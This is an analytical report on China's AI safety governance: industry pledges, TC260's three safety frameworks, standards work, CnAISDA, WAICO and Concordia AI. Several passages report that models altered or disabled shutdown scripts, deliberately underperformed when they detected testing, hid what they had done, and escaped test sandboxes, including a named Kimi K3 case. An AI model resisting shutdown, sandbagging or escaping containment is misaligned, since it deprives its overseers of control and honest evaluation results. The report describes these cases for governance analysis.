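In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the alliance's AI safety commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The pledge proposed a system for testing models during development, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project disagreed, pointing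 out that ten of the 17 also had input into the official standards that put political content first, so the signatories may have meant something different by safety.

The wording alone can't settle this, because companies can run very different tests under the same promise. Outsiders would need to know what each company tests for, what results would make it delay a model, and what it has found. Chinese developers do not seem to have disclosed this much, since none appears on METR's list. Z.AI has gone furthest, with its early testing of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek has been frank in more general terms. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a recent paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

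In February 2026, the alliance led 13 companies in signing further commitments on agent safety. These came before the OpenClaw scare peaked, so the alliance was not simply reacting to the news. But like the earlier pledge, they are not legally binding.

### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Each version lists AI risks and pairs them with technical and administrative remedies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

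All three versions cover loss of control, but the language has changed a good deal. In 2024, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In 2025, it added that such an AI might emerge after a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. According to a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

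Framework 2.0 also proposed that developers build in human control at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that TC260 put human control at the top of its new list of principles for trustworthy AI. Such controls only help if models can't get around them, and the next framework dealt with cases where models had done so.

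TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The framework lists such behaviour as a model defect, alongside hallucination, and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also says that AI has begun to speed up its own development as models learn to improve themselves, and that people should monitor whether this outpaces human control.

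TC260 doesn't name the models involved. The best-known break-out of 2026 involved an OpenAI agent, but Chinese models have done similar things. Reuters reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British testing sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from real systems. By leaving out the names, TC260 can treat the problem as one that every developer shares, but readers don't learn how Chinese models compare.

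Attention to biological risk has been less steady. In Framework 2.0, TC260 warned that people could lose control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that terrorists might obtain it through AI. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably involves such knowledge. One proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. This would address only part of TC260's concern, which also covered models that look up documents while answering a question and can therefore find information absent from their training data.

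The day after Framework 3.0 came out, a journalist asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new framework and its updated list of risks but gave no assessment of his own, according to TMTPost's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？*. This suggests the framework had become the government's standard answer to questions about extreme risks, including ones officials didn't want to discuss in detail.

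The frameworks also cover open-weight models, which matter more in China than anywhere else. In 2025, TC260 warned that such models could help criminals train malicious ones, but it offered little more than a call for better assessment. In 2026, it added that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy. It was equally critical of closed models because outsiders can't easily inspect their safety rules.

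Observers disagree about who the frameworks are for. Thorbecke takes the English version of Framework 3.0 as a sign that China aimed it at the West. But TC260 has supplied an English text since its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic, partly because TC260 released the second version at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. They also point out that the first framework led to Chinese standards, which is better evidence than the language of publication.

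### How a concern becomes a standard

The three frameworks are guidance from a standards committee, and companies have to comply only if a law or a regulator turns that guidance into a requirement. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls Framework 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare the second version with the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster.

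TC260 first plans which standards to write. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, it published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out that framework. Committee members and outside bodies then write drafts and ask for comments. Standards for labelling AI-generated content went through the whole process and were in force by October 2025. Only ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what it does and how many people use it.

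Many of the organisations that draft the rules will later have to follow them. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely, lists among its drafters two of China's largest banks, Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business and data centres of the health, education and emergency ministries. Their involvement makes a standard more practical, because they know what their systems can do, but it also gives companies a chance to remove requirements that would be expensive to meet.

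Among frontier concerns, work on agents has moved fastest. After the OpenClaw warnings, TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program. It then published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks or unauthorised tool use, but TC260 also recommended limits on how independently an agent can act and ways for people to step in. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at blocking improper behaviour by agents and recovering from it.

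The speed is probably due largely to the trouble agents were already causing ordinary users. Officials could see the problem, and cloud companies had commercial reasons to fix it. The risk of AI helping with biological weapons doesn't show up in everyday use. It wasn't among the six priorities for AI safety standards that TC260 published in April 2026, which included agents, safety guardrails, data protection and AI companions.

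Officials admit that the testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Most of these checks are not yet compulsory for frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, has said that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI.

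A general AI law could change that. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers of the largest models to monitor extreme risks and prepare for emergencies. One of them, Zhou Hui, wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development of a dangerous system. But legal experts disagree on whether China needs such a law now, and the government has set no date for one.

### The AI safety working group

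On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up WG9, a working group solely for AI safety. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled most of this work, along with subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's leaders come from five organisations with rather different interests.

| Leader | Role | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Bowen | Chair | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Wei Kai | Vice-chair | CAICT |
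| Zhang Zhen | Vice-chair | CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre |
| Sheng Xiaobao | Vice-chair | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Hou Yuanwei | Vice-chair | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

Zhou heads a laboratory that tests models for deception and self-replication, and his appointment gives him a say in national standards. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But three of his four vice-chairs come from cybersecurity or police bodies, and foreign analysts link the evaluation center to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. These organisations know a great deal about hacking and information control. They have less obvious reason to spend time on a model that deceives its developers, unless it also threatens a network.

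The group has also admitted Concordia AI, so specialists in frontier risks will be able to contribute to the drafting. The group's revision of the 2025 list of planned standards will be a good indication of its priorities. If the revised list includes a standard on deception, loss of control or biological misuse, with a deadline, then the frameworks will have begun to lead to technical work.

Zhou also wants to explore mutual recognition of test results, under which one country would accept another's tests without repeating them. This would save companies money and give testers a reason to agree on methods, but it would be hard to arrange. Each side would need to know which version of a model the other had tested, how it ran the test and what counted as a pass. CAICT's anonymous scores don't provide this information. A foreign government would also hesitate to accept a certificate that covers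 political content, though it might accept a separate result on a topic such as cyberattacks. The idea was still exploratory when Concordia AI reported it.

### Are the tests mainly about politics?

Critics argue that Chinese safety tests mostly enforce the Party's limits on speech, and the compulsory tests are good evidence for this. Under the standards that took effect in November 2025, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. In one set of sample questions, which a body involved in the drafting helped create, promoting human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's move to democracy counts as a danger to national unity. The China Media Project explains that a company must register its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model in China.

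The effects are visible in the models' answers. The China Media Project asked three models in English to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, and two gave only statements about the government's good work. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC) describes a similar test of Kimi K3, which avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the events of 4 June 1989 but readily assessed Donald Trump.

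Refusals like these aren't always the result of Chinese rules. HRIC also cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten leading models, some from outside China, refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. Even so, CAICT largely agrees with the critics about the tests themselves. It wrote in its November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

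Since then, frontier risk has become a larger share of the work. CAICT has added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, TC260 has described specific cases of models escaping control, and agent safety is a priority for new standards. CAICT's coding tests also measure whether a model will help someone attack a computer, which is hard to explain as censorship. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that Chinese institutions test only for political obedience. But they are right about what is mandatory, because companies must pass the political tests to enter the market, while CAICT's frontier tests are voluntary and, for deception and loss of control, have produced few published results.

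The two kinds of testing overlap. A model that resists tricks designed to make it criticise the Party may also resist tricks designed to extract instructions for a weapon. Ng suggested that regulators could add biological weapons to the existing assessment, but a list of questions would only show whether a model refuses to answer. To find out whether it could help someone make a pathogen, testers would need biologists, realistic tasks and a version of the model without its safeguards, none of which the registration system was built to provide.

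## What are the Tsinghua centres and the national association built around them?

Tsinghua University in Beijing employs many of the experts who speak for China on AI safety abroad, though it has no power to approve models or make rules. Xue Lan runs its Institute for AI International Governance, Fu Ying runs its Center for International Security and Strategy, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao runs its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. All three helped create CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

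Tsinghua suits this role. As Singer and colleagues explain, American influence shaped its early years, it has kept close ties with universities abroad, and it trains much of China's technical elite.

### The three centres

Xue's institute works on policy. It advises on Chinese rules, studies how other countries govern AI and organises international conferences, some of which cover frontier risks. Much of its work is on more ordinary subjects. In 2026, for example, it held an event on implementing new UN rules for self-driving vehicles.

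Xue was early to bring the idea of human control into official documents. He chaired an advisory committee to the science ministry that in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. He later led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country, whoever pays for it. In 2024 he, Yao and others published an article in the journal *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He also heads Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme that draws about 80% of its students from outside China.

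Fu's center deals with AI as a national security issue and has long held talks on the subject with American think tanks. She was one of the highest-ranking women in the foreign ministry's history, and in 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles that included safety and controllability. When she introduced CnAISDA to English-speaking readers in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025, she discussed the safety of today's AI and possible risks from future systems. She admitted that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation while geopolitical tensions were so high, but she wanted the leading AI powers to keep some room for work on catastrophic risks.

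Yao puts the danger much more bluntly. At a state-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and his institute runs the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to leading Chinese start-ups and laboratories. Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, though not his views on AI risk.

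Yao's institute also does technical research. In July 2026 he presented a Tsinghua team's latest safety benchmarks and its tools for testing frontier models automatically. He listed misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as three main risks, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Cognitive erosion presumably means that people who rely on AI get worse at thinking for themselves. It is a much less dramatic danger than extinction, but a ministry could find it easier to act on because schools and employers can already see it.

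Xue, Fu and Yao all signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, in which Chinese and foreign scientists warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. The statement came out of a series of dialogues that Yao helps to convene.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes a division of labour in which institutions in Shanghai build the tools for testing models, while institutions in Beijing decide which risks matter and how to govern them. This is roughly right, but the work overlaps more than the description suggests, since Yao's team in Beijing is also building test tools. Triolo credits Tsinghua with work on safety maturity models, which grade how well developed an organisation's safety practices are, but a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave the talk on them at the July 2026 meeting.

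### From rival bids to a single network

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, giving Chinese experts a model to adapt. China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI, but it had no such institute of its own.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a group of governments agreed to form an international network of their AI safety institutes. China attended the summit but did not join the group. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, it had ten members, including Kenya and Singapore. A few Chinese experts took part in some of the meetings as individuals. In *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, considers several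 explanations for China's absence. The Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

The idea of a Chinese institute had already come up in public by then. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised it, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. In July, the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that this goal required research on "frontier safety technology". Some observers took the plenum's decision as a sign that an institute was on its way.

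Several groups had earlier tried to establish themselves as China's AI safety institute (AISI). Zeng Yi, whose institute later published ForesightSafety Bench, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. A Shanghai group with a name similar to an AISI's started in July, and Zeng's own Beijing-AISI followed in September. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese AISI also appeared. Also in September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to an AISI.

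The national body that finally appeared in February 2025 uses the Chinese name on Zeng's slide, but neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group is a member. Zeng is one of the ten experts listed on its website, and his main employer, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a member.

Singer and colleagues think the network format let the government avoid choosing among the institutions that had just competed for the role. That probably also explains why CnAISDA has so few resources of its own. They could all accept a body that took no money or staff from them, but a stronger one would have reopened the argument over who should run it.

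The launch took place on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue chaired the event and called the new body China's equivalent of an AISI. The audience included Tegmark and people from the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. More than 140,000 people watched online, according to the organisers' account, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The programme covered safety but also promoted AI. Tegmark called for safety standards that powerful systems would have to meet before release, while Hu Guodong, from an industry ministry laboratory, described how AI was helping Chinese farms, businesses and doctors.

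China was joining the group of countries with AI safety institutes just as some of its founding members were losing interest. At the same summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The head of the American institute had already resigned, and in June 2025 the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

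### Who belongs to it

CnAISDA started with eight members, and Xue's institute gave the same eight in July 2026:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

Most of the network's members have an obvious reason to belong, but CCID's is less clear. It comes under the industry ministry, as CAICT does, but has done little on AI safety. It supports more than 20 industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association, so it may have joined to help run the network. Singer and colleagues also suggest that it may represent the interests of AI development, to balance the safety specialists. CCID does military work too, including testing services and help for companies that turn military and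 civilian research into products. A foreign government worried about passing useful knowledge to the Chinese military would have to consider this before sharing test methods with the whole network.

Fu has been CnAISDA's main public voice, but the website doesn't include her in its list of experts, and nobody has published an explanation. This lets her speak for the network without holding any position in it, which is convenient for a former diplomat but leaves foreigners unsure how much authority her statements have.

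### What the founding initiative proposes

At the Paris launch, CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals:

1. Build a global system for governing AI safety, with the United Nations at its centre and an active role for safety institutes. The international community should keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
2. Cooperate against the misuse of AI, including disinformation and its use by terrorists and organised crime.
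3. Agree on the science of severe risks and on red lines, and set early warning thresholds for systems that could be catastrophic for humanity or threaten its existence.
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research among scientists, companies and governments.
5. Work together on technical safeguards, through research networks and an international panel of experts to identify and assess risks.
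6. Help developing countries build their own capacity to govern AI, including places to test it.

The third proposal is the clearest statement on frontier risk. France and India announced their own AISIs a month earlier, also as networks of existing bodies, but neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA is structured like the French and Indian institutes, but its concerns are closer to those of the original British one.

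The third proposal is slightly weaker in Chinese. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds", which implies that somebody will decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable, while the Chinese text proposes only early warning of such systems. The difference may just be loose translation, but a foreign negotiator who wanted to agree on thresholds would need to ask which version China meant.

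The first proposal, which is for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, is also in some tension with Fu's defence of open release that same week. Someone could hold both views by treating open release as safe up to a certain level of capability, but the initiative doesn't indicate where that level might be.

The proposals contain no commitments. No member promised to test a model, publish a result or pay for the expert panel. The proposals are mainly useful as an agenda, and they cover most of the subjects a technical negotiation would need.

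### Why its two names differ

CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development". Its Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English version may have been meant to stress safety to foreigners, while the Chinese one kept development first for readers at home.

DigiChina points out that balancing development and security (anquan) is one of Xi's central themes, so Chinese officials would find the word order of the Chinese name quite ordinary. The English name looks like the adapted one, and the network's web address contains the letters "aisi". Both suggest that its founders wanted foreigners to see it as an AISI.

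But if this was a strategy, the people involved didn't follow it very carefully. The organisers' English account of the Paris launch puts "development" before "safety" in its headline but reverses the order near the end. Fu's article called the body a "Network", which is the literal translation, while the website calls it an "Association". The founders may have avoided "network" because the existing group of institutes already called itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The word order alone is weak evidence of China's priorities. CCID's membership is better evidence that development has a real place in the organisation.

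### How it compares with the British institute

CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025. In October it still had no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a very different kind of organisation.

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
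| Staff | More than 100 full-time in mid-2025 | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Budget | £50 million a year at its founding | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Testing | Tests frontier models through the companies that make them | Some members test models, but the network does not |
| Legal status | New government organisation | Network of existing bodies with government support |

The table overstates the gap in one respect, because it leaves out the staff and money of CnAISDA's members. But CnAISDA can't tell its members what to do. If a foreign institute asked it to arrange a joint test of a new model, it would have to persuade a member to run the test, and the member would have to get the model from its developer. The British institute also depends on companies' cooperation, but it has its own testers.

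No one else in the network has clear authority over developers either. Triolo considers the Shanghai laboratory China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused testing laboratory, but he sees little public evidence that it can demand access to a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve one. He also argues that foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's AI safety institute was, since China has built a network of specialised bodies that do different parts of the job. His argument describes the research fairly but is less convincing about responsibility, because somebody has to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model before its release, and a network without that power can only advise.

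### What it has done since 2025

CnAISDA's first big event after Paris was a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main AI event, in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Yao and Xue spoke, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who warn about AI.

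Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, told the audience that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Fu had already said much the same, but Huo was the first official to confirm it publicly. His statement is also consistent with later reports that the network comes under the NDRC. But government support is not an official mandate, and Huo did not announce any funding or powers.

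The most concrete result of the plenary was a new version of the safety commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had collected in December 2024. Companies now also promised to assess the risk of misuse in high-risk situations and to take part in international dialogue. The new version dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots, and did not define the "frontier" risks it mentioned. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies applied the commitments, which Concordia AI found too general to show what any one company does.

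It isn't entirely clear who signed. Concordia AI reported that the website listed five new companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, as well as the original 17. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round. Both reports could be right if the website kept the names from the first round.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening event at the same conference. The hosts included Xue's and Fu's centres and Yao's institute. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how to assess frontier models, how countries could recognise each other's safety standards, and what role safety institutes should play.

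The discussion had become more technical by 2026, when three speakers presented work on measuring AI's capabilities and safety. In Paris, speakers had mostly explained why cooperation mattered. CnAISDA also described its purpose more broadly. It was mainly a partner for dialogue with foreign institutes at its launch, but by July 2026 it said it would also "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote standards.

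However, all the research presented that evening came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. The organisers described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and a "platform", and mentioned no staff, budget or test results of its own. Carnegie's 2025 finding therefore still seems largely to hold. CnAISDA has official backing and a better agenda, and it can bring the right people together, but it has announced nothing that would let it test a model without its members.

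### Has a new world organisation replaced it?

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. That September, Geopolitechs predicted that it would soon replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. Geopolitechs expected the CAC to handle domestic rules and the new organisation to represent China and its allies abroad.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has since been established. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. Xi presented WAICO to the World AI Conference the next day, in his first speech there. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative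 Xi had proposed in 2023.

The first signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that there were 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. He also said China would work to get the organisation running, so it was evidently still being set up.

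WAICO differs from CnAISDA in size and legal status. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). CnAISDA can represent the Chinese side in a meeting with the British institute, whereas WAICO would, at least formally, have to represent all its members, even if the host country turns out to have the most influence.

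Its structure doesn't resemble a safety institute's either. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains that the agreement provides for only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson with regard to fair regional representation, but the agreement doesn't describe the chairperson's role further. There is no separate scientific or testing body. The members could add one later, but they would need specialists to run it, and many of China's specialists already work for CnAISDA's members.

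WAICO's stated purpose is to make AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but Chinese officials talk mostly about development. Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South. In the speech presenting WAICO, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. These offers are useful to governments with little AI of their own, but they have little to do with whether a frontier model might deceive its developers.

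Most outside observers also see WAICO mainly as a bid for influence. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says it could be China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* compares it with the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China makes a similar comparison in DigiChina's *Forum*. She thinks developing countries may find the offer attractive, but says China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes in this one.

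Graylin is more open to working with WAICO. He accepts that China probably intends it to compete with Western-led bodies, but points out that its programme is close to what the United Nations wants to do for developing countries. He suggests that outsiders could take part as observers or help with technical standards for testing. If they did, WAICO might do some of the work Geopolitechs expected of it.

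WAICO has not displaced CnAISDA so far. The two have different members and do different things, and CnAISDA held its evening event on frontier safety two days after the WAICO signing, in the same city. Its guests included people from Britain and the United States, while no major Western democracy had signed the WAICO agreement. The Tsinghua network is still the more useful contact for a foreign institute that wants to compare test methods.

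Geopolitechs was more accurate about where political attention would go. Xi launched WAICO himself, in front of foreign leaders, and its agreement has gone through the national legislature, while CnAISDA has had a few words of support from a planning official. WAICO's first work programme will show whether this attention matters for safety. If the programme includes model testing or a panel on severe risks, the same small group of Chinese experts will have to decide which of the two organisations to give their time to.

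## What does Concordia AI do from outside the state?

Concordia AI is not one of CnAISDA's eight members. It reports on Chinese AI safety in English and Chinese, brings Chinese and foreign experts together, and tests Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities. Many foreigners follow the field mainly through its work, so their understanding depends on its accuracy and independence.

### Status, people and money

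Chinese national law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, so a group that uses the name normally registers as an ordinary company or a non-profit. Founders can set up a company without a government sponsor, while a non-profit usually needs an official body to supervise it. Some cities, including Beijing, certify social enterprises, but certification doesn't create a separate legal form. A foreign partner can therefore learn about Concordia AI's purpose from the label, but not who can inspect its accounts.

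Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and still runs it. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's profile *Brian Tse* (2025), and later advised the Partnership on AI, a US-based group of companies and non-profits. Bush China Foundation's profile *Brian Tse* calls Concordia AI a startup. It was working on AI safety by early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work, previously worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of US-China relations (Oxford AIGI's profile *Kwan Yee Ng*).

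Tse also holds several posts close to the state. GovAI's profile *Brian Tse* lists him as an adviser to the World AI Conference, an expert member of the safety committee of CAICT's industry alliance, and an expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists. Concordia AI is outside the state in that no official body owns it, but it frequently works with official bodies.

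Concordia AI does not appear to publish its accounts, funders or staff numbers. Its team seems small, judging by the names on its publications. Four people wrote its 2026 annual report, and two of them also write most of its newsletter. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore.

Concordia AI's income matters because each likely source would expose it to a different kind of influence. AI companies that paid for advice might not like to see their models at the bottom of a ranking, and foreign donors could make Chinese officials suspicious. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, who wrote about the problem for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". Concordia AI has evidently found enough to operate for years, but outsiders can't tell which funder it depends on most.

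### What its reports have found

Concordia AI's main publication is *State of AI Safety in China*, which covers policy, research, companies, expert opinion and diplomacy. The July 2026 edition covers the year to June 2026 and has a companion website where readers can search Chinese papers and research groups. It identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), identified only 11. The 2026 edition also finds that the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

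The measured growth in papers depends heavily on the starting date. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcast episode from summer 2026, uses Concordia AI's database to describe a more than tenfold rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023. But Concordia AI had already counted nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year in its spring 2024 edition, which would make the rise to the spring 2026 level about fourfold. Both figures show real growth, but the fourfold one is the safer guide because even a small increase produces a large multiple when the starting point is close to zero.

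The reports are most useful when they follow a document from one draft to the next. Ng gave an example in her 2024 talk. In February of that year, a technical document from TC260 suggested that developers pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. In May, the committee's first draft of a more authoritative national standard based on that document didn't mention these long-term risks. A foreigner who had read only the February text would have thought Chinese standards were further along than they were.

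### Its forums and the visit to OpenAI

Concordia AI holds its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai each summer. The 2026 speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy for technology. Their topics included open-weight models and AI systems that improve themselves. Concordia AI uses the conference to bring together foreign scientists and the heads of Chinese institutions.

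Concordia AI also holds smaller, more technical meetings. In December 2024, it worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation to bring together more than 20 specialists from at least six countries to work towards agreement on how to test AI for safety. Concordia AI published a summary that didn't attribute views to named people, so participants could disagree with their own governments or employers in private. Readers can't tell from such a summary whether a Chinese participant accepted a point or just didn't object to it.

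In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises Politico's report on the trip. In the same report, Politico wrote that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI.

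Ng said the American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia AI can report what Chinese scientists and companies think about this, but it can't speak for the government. China's foreign ministry had just dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" in September, after American AI leaders called for a slowdown, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026).

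Tse and Ng said that their meetings in America covered the possibility of coordinating a slowdown. Their willingness to discuss publicly an idea that Beijing had rejected weeks earlier is some evidence of independence. The evidence would be stronger if they had argued for the idea, because their account of the meetings could also describe a briefing on why Beijing opposes it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed a decision because of the visit.

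### How the risk monitor works

Concordia AI's most ambitious project is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a website that compares the dangers of leading models. It started with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and tracked cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. By August 2026 it covered 47 models and had added manipulation to the risks it tracked.

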